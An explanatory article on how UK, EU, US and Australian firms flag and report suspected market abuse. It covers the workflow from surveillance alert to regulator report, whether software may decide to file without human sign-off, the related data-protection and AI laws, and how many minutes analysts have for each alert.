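# Human sign-off before a firm reports suspected market abuse to the regulator

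## How suspected market abuse is flagged and reported

Market abuse is the legal term in the UK and the European Union for trading on secret information and for rigging prices. Banks, brokers and trading venues must monitor the orders that pass through them for signs of it. They report suspicious activity to a regulator, which in the UK is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), by filing a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). Software does most of the monitoring because there are too many orders for staff to read. A person usually decides whether to send a report after the software flags something, and this decision is called the sign-off.

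### Insider dealing and market manipulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, defines insider dealing as using inside information to buy or sell a financial instrument that the information concerns. Information is "inside" if it is precise, not yet public, and likely to move the price significantly once published. Cancelling or changing an order because of such information is also insider dealing. The UK kept the regulation in amended form after leaving the EU.

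The usual example of insider dealing involves a takeover. A bidder normally offers more than the market price, so the target's shares jump on the day of the announcement. If someone at the bank advising the bidder buys the target's shares a week earlier, that is insider dealing. It is also insider dealing if a friend buys on that person's tip and knows, or ought to know, that the tip is inside information. The FCA's handbook also covers a spread bet on the target's share price, even though the person placing the bet never owns a share.

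The form of market manipulation that matters most for surveillance software is placing orders that give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Suppose a trader wants to sell 5,000 shares for more than the current £10.00. The trader enters buy orders for 100,000 shares just below that price. Other people take this for real demand and raise their own bids, and the trader sells at £10.05 and cancels the buy orders. *Manipulative trading practices*, a guide for banks by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, cites a 2015 judgment that uses two terms for this conduct. "Layering" is placing several orders on one side of the market that are "designed not to trade", and "spoofing" refers to the false impression they create of what the trader intends.

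Both offences usually depend on facts that order data do not contain, such as what the trader knew or intended. A lucky purchase before a takeover bid leaves the same record as one made on inside information, and many honest traders cancel orders. The Market Abuse Regulation also allows people who hold inside information to trade for legitimate reasons, as when a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day) is doing its normal business. A match with a suspicious pattern is therefore only a reason to look further.

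### From an order to a report

In an invented example, a broker's client who has traded only shares in large banks for four years buys 40,000 shares in a mid-sized engineering company at £2.50 on a Tuesday. The following Monday a competitor announces a bid for the company, the price jumps to £3.35, and the client sells at a gain of £34,000.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), which details the duty to report suspected market abuse, requires firms to monitor every order and trade, including changed or cancelled orders. Surveillance software checks these data using detection rules or statistical models. A rule has fixed settings and might, for example, flag every client who bought a share in the seven days before news moved its price by more than 10%. A model scores how unusual a trade is compared with past trading and flags any trade that scores high enough. Both produce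 alerts, which are notices that an order or trade matches a pattern worth checking.

The example rule can only produce an alert on the engineering shares after the bid is public, because it works backwards from the price jump. Its settings also limit what it catches, so it would have produced no alert if the client had bought a fortnight before the announcement. Some suspicions come from staff instead of software, when a salesperson or trader notices something odd and takes it to compliance, the department that keeps the firm within the rules.

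A surveillance analyst typically then does triage, the first sorting of alerts into those closed and those investigated further. The analyst closes an alert if it has an ordinary explanation, such as that the client buys the same share every month or that a newspaper had already reported the talks. Some firms also let software close certain alerts without human review, which is called automatic closure.

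The analyst finds no ordinary explanation for the purchase of the engineering shares, so the alert goes on to investigation, often by a senior analyst. The FCA's *ANNEX STOR template*, the form on which firms report, shows roughly what this involves. It has space for the client's trading habits over the past 12 months, the size of the order against the client's average, whether the client had traded this company before, the client's job, and any known tie to the company whose shares are at issue. Firms can attach emails and recordings of conversations. The senior analyst might find that the purchase was eight times the client's usual size, and that the client works for an accounting firm that advised the bidder. This would not prove that the client knew of the bid, but the legal threshold for reporting is reasonable suspicion, which must be based on facts but does not require proof.

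The analyst cannot tell the client that a report is being prepared. Under the FCA's *Article 5 Reporting obligations*, the UK wording of the rule, a firm must complete the STOR without letting the suspect know about it, including through requests for information to fill in the form. The analyst therefore works mostly from what the firm already holds, usually without the client's own account of the trade, which might settle the matter quickly.

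A junior analyst or, in some firms, software may draft a report of the findings. The draft describes the trades, states which offence they could amount to and why, and identifies the suspect. A compliance officer then reads it and decides whether to submit it. These job titles come from custom rather than law, and in a small firm one person may do everything from triage to sign-off. The report template requires the name and position of the person "in charge of the submission", but has no field for the person who decided to report, if that was somebody else.

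If a firm decides to report suspected abuse, it files through Connect, the FCA's online portal. The FCA's *How to report suspected market abuse as a firm or trading venue* lists a helpline for questions about the form, but its staff will not advise on whether to submit, because that decision belongs to the firm. Whether or not it reports, the firm must keep its analysis and reasons for five years. A firm that notices odd trading in which it had no part, and so lacks the full facts, can send a shorter notice called a market observation. Financial Institutions News (2026) reports 302 market observations for 2025, nearly 200 of them about manipulation.

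### What happens after filing

The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, about 15 per working day. Of these, 3,124 concerned insider dealing, 679 concerned market manipulation, and three concerned neither. Roughly nine in ten STORs were about shares.

According to the FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, FCA staff triage every report and aim to finish within 30 days of receiving it. They then close it with no further action or open a preliminary review to gather more information. They may also pass it to regulators abroad. The average time from receipt to closure, or to the end of the review if there was one, was 122 days in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 80 in 2024. These averages combine reports closed at triage with reports that led to a long review. They are also grouped by year of closure,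 so clearing old cases raises that year's average. On 30 September 2025, 71 preliminary reviews were open.

In the counts for earlier years below, the figures from 2021 on are the FCA's own. Those for 2018 and 2019 come from Finextra, a financial technology news site, and those for 2020 come from the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow.

| Year | STORs | Insider dealing | Market manipulation | Source |
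|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,926 | | | Finextra |
| 2019 | 5,455 | 4,623 | 822 | Finextra |
| 2020 | 4,239 | 3,553 | 680 | Regulation Tomorrow |
| 2021 | 4,871 | 4,234 | 637 | FCA |
| 2022 | 4,008 | 3,367 | 640 | FCA |
| 2023 | 4,375 | 3,673 | 701 | FCA |
| 2024 | 4,528 | 3,945 | 581 | FCA |
| 2025 | 3,806 | 3,124 | 679 | FCA |

The total number of reports fell by 16% in 2025. Reports of insider dealing fell by 21%, while reports of manipulation rose by 17%. Firms sent 43 reports of manipulation in commodities in November 2025, up from 5 in November 2024, and that increase accounts for 38 of the year's 98 additional manipulation reports.

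The counts alone don't show whether the fall reflects less crime or worse surveillance. When the total dropped in 2019, the FCA thought there might be several reasons, including that some firms had begun to restrict clients whose trading would otherwise have led to reports. In Hickman & Rose's *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026), the lawyer Tom Bushnell described the FCA's recent enforcement as probably "one of many" factors in the 2025 fall. Nobody has published a breakdown that would settle the question, and a firm whose own count falls is similarly unlikely to know why until it looks at its alerts.

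ESMA's *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025), a survey by the EU's securities regulator, counted 5,981 STORs across 30 other European countries in 2024, down 8% from the year before. In all, 659 investment firms filed at least one. If those firms had filed every STOR, they would have averaged about nine each. The true average was lower because trading venues filed some. A few large firms surely file far more, but for many compliance officers approving a STOR must be an occasional event.

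Few of the reports lead to anything the public hears about. Bushnell says only a "tiny fraction" result in an investigation. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* lists three enforcement actions against individuals for insider dealing in 2024/25: two people charged and one confiscation order. Cases take years, so dividing three by the same year's STORs would not give a success rate. Still, there were several thousand STORs and only three actions, so whoever signs will rarely see an outcome that confirms or refutes their decision.

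### The two errors

The person signing off can err by holding back a report that the facts supported or by approving one that they did not. Either decision should be judged by what the firm knew, or could have known from its own files, at the time. Reasonable suspicion requires less than proof, so a firm may have been right to file a report even if the client turns out to be innocent. A false positive is an alert or draft report about conduct that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion, so a report is not a false positive just because the FCA closes it with no further action.

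If a firm fails to report suspected abuse, the abuse may go undetected, although the FCA also does its own monitoring. Financial Institutions News' *FCA update on market abuse and manipulation* (2022) describes algorithms run over more than 30 million transaction reports and 100 million order reports a day. This monitoring caught trades in the case of Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a UK investment firm that the FCA fined £338,000 in March 2026. The firm had introduced a new order system in June 2024 without connecting it to its surveillance software, and trades on assets worth about $3.05 billion went unmonitored before October.

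According to Norton Rose Fulbright's summary of the case, the FCA itself spotted trades from the gap in which clients had bought shares they had never traded before, just before price-sensitive news. They made £433,685 on one share and about £1.6 million on another. The firm filed STORs on them only after the FCA got in touch. When it ran the missing months through its software, it got 2,916 alerts and filed more late STORs. In February 2025, after the firm had connected the system, another client made £3,359,841 on news of a possible sale. The software produced alerts about the size of the orders but none for insider dealing, because its seven-day look-back period was too short.

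Much of what went wrong at Dinosaur happened before any compliance officer had a draft to approve or reject, and even a careful reviewer cannot act on an alert that was never generated. The FCA's own detection is also a poor reason for firms to be less careful. It works from trading data, while the firm holds the emails, recorded calls and account files that might show why a client bought, and abuse that both miss does not appear in any statistics.

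An unfounded report can harm the person it names, and it takes up the time of FCA staff, who have to triage it like any other. It gives the regulator the person's name, date of birth, address, job and account numbers, along with an allegation, and the regulator may share these with regulators abroad. The person may not be told about the report, in which case they can't correct a mistake. Firms may also close the accounts of people they suspect. Regulated firms closed 357 accounts on suspicion of market abuse in 2024/25, up from 255 the year before, which the FCA counts as an improvement. Its figures do not show how many of those account holders had done nothing wrong, or how many had been the subject of a STOR.

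So the firm bears some of the harm from a missed report, because it may be fined, but hardly any of the harm from an unfounded one. This should encourage approvers to file when in doubt. The clearest testimony comes from the United States and concerns a different filing, the suspicious activity report (SAR), which covers financial crime in general, including money laundering and fraud. Thomson Reuters cites an expert, Richards, who knows of institutions punished for missing or late SARs but of none punished for filing too many. The same incentive probably applies to STORs, but its strength in the UK is hard to judge. The FCA lists three enforcement outcomes against firms for weak market abuse controls in 2022/23 and none in the two years after that. A broker also has reasons not to file, since a report takes work and the suspect may be a good client.

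## Where the law requires a person to decide

No EU or UK rule explicitly requires a person to approve each STOR. The delegated regulation on STORs requires "an appropriate level of human analysis", but how much that means is debatable now that software can both flag and assess a case. The US and Australian rules on equivalent reports do not mention human analysis. General laws on AI and automated decisions matter mostly for what a firm does to clients and staff after a suspicion arises, such as closing an account.

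### Reasonable suspicion and "without delay"

Under Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, a firm must notify the regulator without delay once it reasonably suspects that an order or trade could be actual or attempted insider dealing or market manipulation. Neither that regulation nor the delegated regulation defines reasonable suspicion. The closest to a definition is recital 10 of the delegated regulation, where the European Commission wrote that firms should base their analysis on facts, "not speculation or presumption". Courts use recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

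In the invented case of the engineering shares, the facts are in the firm's files, above all the client's job at a firm that advised the bidder. If the client had instead been a dentist with no known tie to either company, the size and timing of the purchase would still be facts, but the belief that somebody must have tipped off the dentist would be close to presumption. Two careful officers could disagree about whether to report the dentist, and the regulation would not resolve their disagreement.

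In the final report on its draft of the delegated regulation, ESMA (2015) considered the related case of a broker that sees only part of a client's trading because the client also uses other brokers. ESMA thought a firm should generally decide based on what it sees and knows, including public information, and should not make presumptions about trades elsewhere. A firm that has good reasons to suspect something it cannot confirm should make that clear in the STOR. When an order passes through several firms, each has its own duty to assess and report it, even if another has already done so.

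The requirement to report "without delay" sets no fixed number of days. An earlier draft suggested reporting within two weeks of the trade as a guide, but ESMA dropped this after consultation. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), many respondents had argued that any period should start when the firm forms its suspicion, and the final text follows that approach. Firms still may not take as long as they like to form a suspicion, because recital 10 calls for analysis "as quickly as practicable". They also may not delay a report to add more trades to it or to send it with other reports. A telephone call to the regulator does not fulfil the duty to report.

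When a suspicion arises long after the trade, the firm must still report it and explain the delay in the STOR. The delay is easy to explain for the engineering shares, because nothing about the purchase looked odd until the bid became public. It is much harder to explain for a firm like Dinosaur Merchant Bank, which left months of orders unmonitored.

The regulation leaves unclear whose suspicion triggers the duty to report. Suppose a senior analyst concludes on Monday that there are grounds to report, and the compliance officer reads the draft on Thursday. The firm has delayed for three days if the analyst's conclusion counts as the firm's suspicion, but not if only the officer's does. ESMA wrote that the duty to detect lies with whichever individual has the suspicion, wherever that person works in the firm, while the firm bears the legal responsibility for reporting. This suggests that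 the firm's suspicion dates from Monday, but does not settle the question. A firm would be prudent to assume it may have to justify the time spent waiting for sign-off.

### Whether software may file a STOR alone

Article 3(4) of the delegated regulation, the main provision on people, requires firms to have arrangements and procedures that ensure an appropriate level of human analysis in monitoring, detecting and identifying orders and trades that could be abusive. Trading venues must also use human analysis in their work to prevent abuse. Recital 1 states that trained staff should carry out the analysis, and Article 4 requires regular training. The recital also states that the process will probably need some automation. If the regulator asks, a firm must show how far it has automated its systems and why they suit its size and business.

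Article 3(4) does not list submission among the tasks that require human analysis. The articles on assessing, timing and completing a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) do not mention human analysis either. A firm might therefore ask whether its software could investigate an alert, write the STOR and file it before anyone had read it.

There is a good case that software could not lawfully decide to report on its own. A firm that has identified an order as possibly abusive, on the facts, has a reasonable suspicion about it, or very nearly. If people must take part in identifying such orders, they must therefore take part in the finding that triggers the report. Under Recital 9, firms should not report every order that sets off an alert, because that would be inconsistent with assessing case by case whether there are reasonable grounds. An alert therefore can't serve as the decision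 to report. Article 5(3) also requires firms to base a STOR on facts and analysis, taking into account all the information available to them. For a broker, that includes recorded calls and account files, which software connected only to order data would not examine.

The drafting history also supports this side. ESMA wrote that there should "always be an element of human analysis" in detecting abuse. It also expected firms' judgments about reasonable suspicion to matter more under the new rules, because those rules covered more instruments and kinds of conduct. Every STOR must also name a natural person in charge of the submission.

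The opposing argument starts from the wording of Article 3(4), which requires firms to have arrangements and procedures but does not impose a duty for each report. An "appropriate" level implies that the level can vary, so perhaps a firm could meet it with staff who set the detection rules, investigate difficult alerts and check a sample of the rest. Recital 9 forbids reporting every alert, but software that examines each alert and reports only a few does not do that. When ESMA drafted the rules in 2015, it had in mind systems that compared trades with preset parameters. A current language model can read a client's emails, compare the trade with the account's history and write reasons specific to that client. It is difficult to deny that this is an assessment of the individual case.

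The references to judgement are also weaker support for requiring a human decision than they appear. Recital 12 concerns the judgement of "persons" who arrange or execute trades, and in this regulation such a person is usually a company. The person in charge of the submission could be a head of department who has never seen the report. ESMA wanted human analysis because it thought a mix of people and software would probably be the most effective form of surveillance. Better software could make that prediction false.

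On balance, the first argument is stronger, at least under current law. A firm that sends alerts straight to the regulator clearly breaks the rules. A firm whose software assesses each case properly has an arguable defence, but it would have to claim that its level of human analysis was appropriate even though no person had examined the cases it identified as suspicious. It would also gain little from the risk, because many firms file so few STORs that reading them all takes little work.

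Firms have far more to gain from automating the decision not to report than the decision to report, and the rules on it are looser. Detection must involve human analysis, but the regulation doesn't require a person to look at every alert. According to ESMA, firms need to document only the alerts they examined as potentially suspicious, so an alert closed by software may leave no recorded reason. Automating the decision not to report also carries a greater risk of missing abuse, because automatic closure can hide it from everyone at the firm, whereas an automatic filing would at least reach a regulator's staff.

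UK law still matches the EU text on these points. In the FCA handbook's copy of the UK version of the European Commission's regulation, Article 3 differs in substance only in that it refers to UK trading venues and names the FCA as the regulator. According to the handbook, the article was last updated on 1 January 2021. The UK government's copy of the regulation, current to 2 September 2026, has the same requirement for human analysis, although the government's website does not show amendments made by the FCA. A firm that operates in both London and Paris can use the same approval procedure in each, unless the two regulators come to interpret "appropriate" differently.

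### What a firm may delegate

The limits on outsourcing also suggest where the European Commission expected firms to exercise judgement themselves. Article 3(6) allows a broker or bank to delegate monitoring, detection and identification to another company in its group. Article 3(7) allows it to delegate only data analysis and alert generation to an outside provider. Both require a written agreement and leave the firm fully responsible.

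A London broker that belongs to an international bank may have the bank's surveillance team in Warsaw investigate its alerts and identify suspicious trades. It may also pay a software company to analyse its orders and produce alerts. But if the software company's staff decided which alerts to investigate and which to close, that would look like identification, which Article 3(7) does not cover. The same objection applies if the software company runs a model on its own servers that closes alerts for the broker. The broker could reply that it is only using a tool and has delegated nothing. The regulation predates such services and doesn't settle the point, so the broker would be safer if it kept the power to reopen any alert and used it.

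A firm that uses an outside provider must keep enough expertise to evaluate the provider's work and have direct access to the relevant information about the data analysis and alerts. This makes it risky to buy a system whose alerts nobody at the firm can explain.

Neither provision lists the decision to submit among the things a firm may delegate. ESMA wrote that, even within a group, the firm that delegates the monitoring should submit the STOR itself and should still be able to add its own analysis to the alerts it receives. The regulation does not expressly forbid an approver in London from forwarding whatever arrives from Warsaw, but doing so is hard to reconcile with ESMA's position.

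### Secrecy and the record of reasons

The ban on tipping off a suspect about a report also applies inside the firm. Under Article 5(4), a firm must have procedures to keep the STOR from anyone whose job does not require them to know about it. This limits whom the person signing off can ask for a second opinion. The salesperson who deals with the client may know why the client bought the shares, but a question from compliance could reveal that a report is coming. ESMA's reason for the ban was that a leak could endanger the regulator's investigation.

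Firms must keep their analysis and reasons for five years, and the regulator can ask to see them. During the consultation, some respondents objected to keeping records of near misses, cases that a firm investigates but does not report. ESMA kept the requirement, arguing that these records help firms refine their systems and spot repeated behaviour, since several purchases that each seemed innocent may look suspicious together. That benefit depends on someone reading the old files when a new alert arrives.

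The regulation does not require the record to include the decision-maker's name, the time they spent, or whether the software had recommended the same outcome. A firm can therefore comply with the rule on records and still be unable to show later whether its approver did more than agree with the software. Article 2(5) requires an audit and internal review of the whole system at least once a year, which gives the firm a chance to notice this gap.

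### The newer rule for crypto-assets

The EU has since written a similar rule, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/885, for firms that arrange or execute trades in crypto-assets such as bitcoin. It took effect on 9 September 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulation on RTS on market abuse under MiCA published in OJ* (2025). Article 5, as reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on market abuse* (2025), requires firms to have systems for assessing, "for the purpose of submitting a STOR", whether there are signs of market abuse. Those systems must include an appropriate level of human analysis.

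The new crypto rule requires human analysis when assessing whether to report, while the older rule requires it in monitoring, detection and identification. In *Publication of Delegated Regulation regarding market abuse monitoring and reporting obligations*, the Maltese law firm Ganado Advocates reads the crypto rule as requiring human analysis throughout monitoring too. A crypto exchange that let software alone decide which reports to file would therefore find it harder to defend itself than a share broker would.

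Both sides of the argument about shares can use this difference. A broker could argue that the Commission knows how to attach human analysis to the reporting decision and did not do so in 2016. The other side could reply that the Commission only spelled out what it had always assumed. The recitals of the two regulations are nearly identical on the need for trained staff. The reply seems more plausible, because it would be strange to want closer human attention for a suspicious trade in bitcoin than for one in a listed company's shares, but it is an inference about the Commission's intentions. Even the crypto rule applies to a firm's systems and does not require a named person to approve each STOR.

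The crypto rule also has a wider ban on tipping off, which covers the alerts and the assessment as well as the report. A firm may not reveal an alert even if it later closes the case. Under a recital, firms should also log access to alerts. The rule lets firms collect additional personal data, but only to ensure appropriate human analysis. Linking the extra data to human analysis is sensible, since a reviewer who sees only a wallet address has little to analyse.

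### The United States

A US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, reports suspected market abuse by a customer in a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. *Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions*, in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), applies to transactions of at least $5,000 if the firm "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that one of four conditions holds. Two of them concern hiding criminal proceeds and evading money-laundering rules. The two that best fit insider dealing are that the customer is using the firm to facilitate a crime, and that the trade is out of character for the customer and the firm knows of no reasonable explanation for it "after examining the available facts".

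A US firm must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may be a basis for a SAR. If it has not identified a suspect, it can take up to another 30 days to do so. The filing period starts earlier than the European one because it runs from the detection of facts rather than from the suspicion they lead to, so a US firm must fit much of its investigation, as well as its sign-off, into the same 30 days. Where several broker-dealers handled the same transaction, one report is enough if it contains all the relevant facts. A firm need not file a SAR on securities law violations by itself or its employees if it reports them to the Securities and Exchange Commission or an industry regulator, so insider dealing by one of its own traders may never appear in a SAR.

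The rule does not require a person to approve a suspicious activity report. Its phrase about examining the facts implies some investigation, but does not specify who or what must do it.

The clearest official view on automatic filing comes from money-laundering work at banks. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, answered a bank that wanted software to file certain suspicious activity reports (SARs) without a manual investigation. These reports concerned structuring, which is splitting up cash payments to avoid the report that banks must make on cash transactions above $10,000. The software would detect the pattern, fill in the form and write the narrative. The bank would exclude a case from automatic filing if there was any other kind of alert, an earlier SAR on the customer, or other high-risk activity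 close in time. It would also review a sample of the reports after filing.

The OCC agreed that this was consistent with its own rules. It reasoned that "reason to suspect" implies a duty of care, but that the amount of review can vary with the difficulty of the judgement. A series of cash deposits just below the limit may be grounds for suspicion on its own, while activity that departs from a customer's habits might need a manual review before the bank has a basis for suspicion. The OCC relied on the words in its rule for banks about examining the available facts, and the rule for broker-dealers contains the same words.

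That reasoning gives little support for filing insider-dealing reports automatically. The purchase of the engineering shares departs from the client's habits, and its meaning depends on facts about the client's job and the bidder's advisers. The letter also has no authority over broker-dealers. The OCC expressly gave no opinion on FinCEN's parallel rules, or on whether automatic reports would have the protection from lawsuits that a SAR normally carries. Firms could still use the letter's method of excluding the harder cases first and testing a sample afterwards.

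FinCEN and the bank regulators left the letter in place when they published *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) in October. The answers expressly cover broker-dealers. One confirms that a firm need not document a decision not to file a SAR, and that if it chooses to, a short statement will usually be enough. This is the sharpest difference from the EU and the UK. A US broker must keep filed SARs and their supporting documents for five years, but if it wrongly closes a case without filing, it may have no record that would reveal the mistake. An international firm therefore has good reason to apply the European standard everywhere.

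US officials have also accepted that, in at least one area, staff need not look for activity the software misses. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes Christina Cornell-Pape of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, on cash structuring that a bank's automated system does not flag: "you just don't have to manually look through the information". Her remark concerned banks and a simple pattern of cash payments, so it would be a mistake to treat it as permission to ignore trades that surveillance software misses.

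The duty to file has not changed in 2026, although the rules around it may change. In April FinCEN proposed new requirements for firms' anti-money-laundering programmes, which would apply to broker-dealers (DLA Piper, 2026). The proposal does not revise SAR reporting, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. In late October Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the US agencies' programme rules as proposals. Investment advisers have until 1 January 2028 to comply with SAR requirements, which will apply to them for the first time, according to FinCEN. FinCEN has continued to enforce the anti-money-laundering law, and in August it imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations, its largest against a broker-dealer under that law.

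In September 2026, Morrison Foerster reports, FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as long as they do not reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR). The statement was for banks and credit unions, but the broker-dealer rule makes a similar distinction between the report and the underlying facts. A US reviewer may therefore be able to get an explanation from the client, while a UK or EU reviewer usually has to decide without one.

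### Australia

Australia's rule does not require human analysis or sign-off. Under Rule 5.11.1 of the market integrity rules for securities markets, a broker with reasonable grounds to suspect insider trading or manipulation must notify the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) as soon as practicable. The notice must give the reasons for the suspicion and whatever details of the order or trade the broker knows. A broker does not have to notify ASIC if it has already reported the information to the country's financial intelligence agency under money-laundering law. ASIC calls the notice a suspicious activity report, but it is more like a STOR than the US filing of that name.

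### General laws on AI and automated decisions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and watch for automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of one, without adequate checking. The Act does not require a person to approve every output, even for these systems. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

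Surveillance of clients' trades is probably not high-risk under the Act, because detecting market abuse at a private firm is not on its list of high-risk uses. The law enforcement category covers systems used by authorities or on their behalf. A broker fulfilling its own duty to report is not obviously acting on the regulator's behalf, though one could argue that it is. The financial category covers credit scoring and certain insurance pricing.

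Surveillance of a bank's own traders is less clear, because the list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Software that scores each trader's conduct and influences bonuses or dismissals could well be covered, while software that flags suspicious orders regardless of who placed them seems not to be. The start date of the duties for uses on this list makes no difference to most market abuse surveillance. It was originally 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

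Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice broadened the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores by computer, and a bank refused a loan on the basis of one. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply at a broker. If a model scores clients for suspicion and an officer approves a report on every client who scores highly, the decision may still fall under Article 22 despite the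 officer's signature.

It is less certain that filing a STOR affects the client significantly enough. The regulator's staff assess the report themselves, so they do not draw strongly on the firm's score the way the bank did on SCHUFA's. Closing the client's account because of the same score is a much clearer case, since the client loses the service at once. A firm should therefore treat the account decision separately from the STOR and give it its own human review, even if the same officer makes both decisions.

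The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law with more permissive provisions. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Firms may generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including telling the person about the decision and letting them contest it. Tighter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or religion.

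These safeguards are hard to reconcile with a STOR. If an automatic filing counted as a significant decision, the firm would have to tell the client about it under one law and conceal it under another. An exemption might resolve the conflict, but a firm can avoid it entirely by having a person actually decide whether to file each report, rather than approve it as a formality. This is perhaps the most practical reason for a human sign-off in general law.

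### The reporting rules compared

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Deadline | Human role | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK, financial instruments | Reasonable suspicion that an order or trade could be market abuse | Without delay once the firm forms the suspicion | Appropriate level of human analysis in monitoring, detection and identification; no express approval of each STOR | Analysis and reasons for reporting or not reporting, for five years |
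| EU, crypto-assets | Reasonable suspicion of past, present or likely market abuse | Without delay | Appropriate level of human analysis in the assessment for a STOR | Recital 2 expects firms to log access to alerts |
| US, broker-dealers | At least $5,000, and the firm knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of four conditions | 30 days from detecting the facts; up to 60 if there is no suspect | None stated | SARs and supporting documents for five years; no duty to document a decision not to file |
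| Australia, securities brokers | Reasonable grounds to suspect insider trading or manipulation | As soon as practicable | None stated | None in Rule 5.11.1 itself |

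## How much time an analyst has for each alert

The reporting rules set no minimum time for reviewing an alert. A firm determines how much time analysts have, often without meaning to, when it decides how many analysts to employ and how sensitive to make its software. The average time per alert is the analysts' total working time divided by the number of alerts, and it can be a few minutes.

### Minutes per alert

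Suppose a firm gets 1,200 alerts a day and has 12 analysts, who each spend six hours a day reviewing them. Together they have 72 hours, or 4,320 minutes, so an alert gets 3.6 minutes on average and each analyst handles 100 a day. Over 250 working days, the firm gets 300,000 alerts. If one in 5,000 should be reported, that makes 60 a year, or five for each analyst.

In 3.6 minutes an analyst can read a summary of the trade, look at a price chart and perhaps check whether the client has bought the share before. The analyst has no time to listen to a ten-minute recorded call or read the client's emails from the weeks before a takeover bid. In the engineering shares example, an analyst working at this pace would probably notice the client's tie to the bidder only if the screen already showed the client's employer and the bidder's advisers.

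Analysts can spend more time on some alerts than on others. If they close 90% of alerts in one minute each, they have 27 minutes for each of the other 120, which is enough to read an account file. The decision made in that first minute then matters most, because an alert closed at that point never gets the longer review. If the first look takes even two minutes, each remaining alert gets only 18.

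Even 3.6 minutes is optimistic, because it assumes that all 12 analysts work every day. If each takes 25 days' leave without cover, the firm loses 300 days of work, enough to review 30,000 alerts. Analysts also need time for training, meetings and writing down their reasons.

### Why most escalated alerts are false positives

Suppose the firm's analysts are very good. They escalate 99% of the alerts that deserve a report, and they correctly close 99% of the alerts that do not. A year's work would look like this:

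| | Deserves a report | False positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 59 | 2,999 | 3,058 |
| Closed | 1 | 296,941 | 296,942 |
| Total | 60 | 299,940 | 300,000 |

The analysts escalate about 3,000 false positives because there are so many alerts that even 1% is a large number. Only about one escalated alert in 52 deserves a report. The analysts have still done decent work, since triage has raised the share of reportable cases nearly a hundredfold, from one in 5,000. But whoever investigates the escalated alerts has to expect to find nothing reportable in the great majority of them, without assuming that any particular alert is a false positive.

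The share of escalated alerts that are reportable depends far more on how rare reportable cases are than on small differences in the analysts' skill. If one alert in 100 were reportable, the same analysts would escalate 2,970 reportable cases and 2,970 false positives, so the share would be half. A firm that wants fewer wasted investigations may therefore gain more from better detection rules than from telling its analysts to be more careful.

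Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this work. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99.98% of the time and would miss all 60 reportable cases. Hurried work is also hard to detect from the number of escalated alerts. If time pressure cut the share of reportable cases that analysts caught from 99% to 80%, the firm would miss 12 a year instead of one, but escalated alerts would fall only from 3,058 to 3,047. These figures exclude any effect that the rarity of real cases has on analysts' attention.

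The firm would also have about 12 escalated alerts a day. If each took two hours to investigate, they would take up about 24 of the team's 72 hours. Unless the firm had separate investigators, the average time for triage would drop to about 2.4 minutes per alert.

### Published caseloads

Official statistics are little help in checking whether such numbers are realistic. ESMA's figures and the FCA's yearly figures count the reports that regulators receive, but not the time analysts spent on the alerts behind them or the number of those alerts, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of alerts to reports.

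The invented firm seems to be a large one. In 2024, investment firms sent 76% of the 6,763 notifications that ESMA counted, including some that did not qualify as STORs. That is an average of just under eight for each firm that filed at least one STOR. Sixty reportable alerts would be well above that, although one report can cover several alerts.

Alert volumes mostly become public when a regulator punishes a firm. Dinosaur Merchant Bank's 2,916 late alerts came from roughly four months of unmonitored trading, or about 35 per working day. One analyst reviewing alerts for six hours a day could have spent about ten minutes on each. This example covers only one small firm, and its look-back period was too short, so the number of alerts it should have had is unknown.

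The published caseload closest to the invented firm's comes from money-laundering work. In December 2021 FinCEN fined CommunityBank of Texas $8 million. According to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021), three analysts at the bank each struggled to review 100 alerts a day. If each had six hours a day for review, that would be the same 3.6 minutes per alert. Outside examiners approved the bank's programme during the five years for which FinCEN found it wilfully deficient, so a clean examination is weak evidence that a caseload is manageable.

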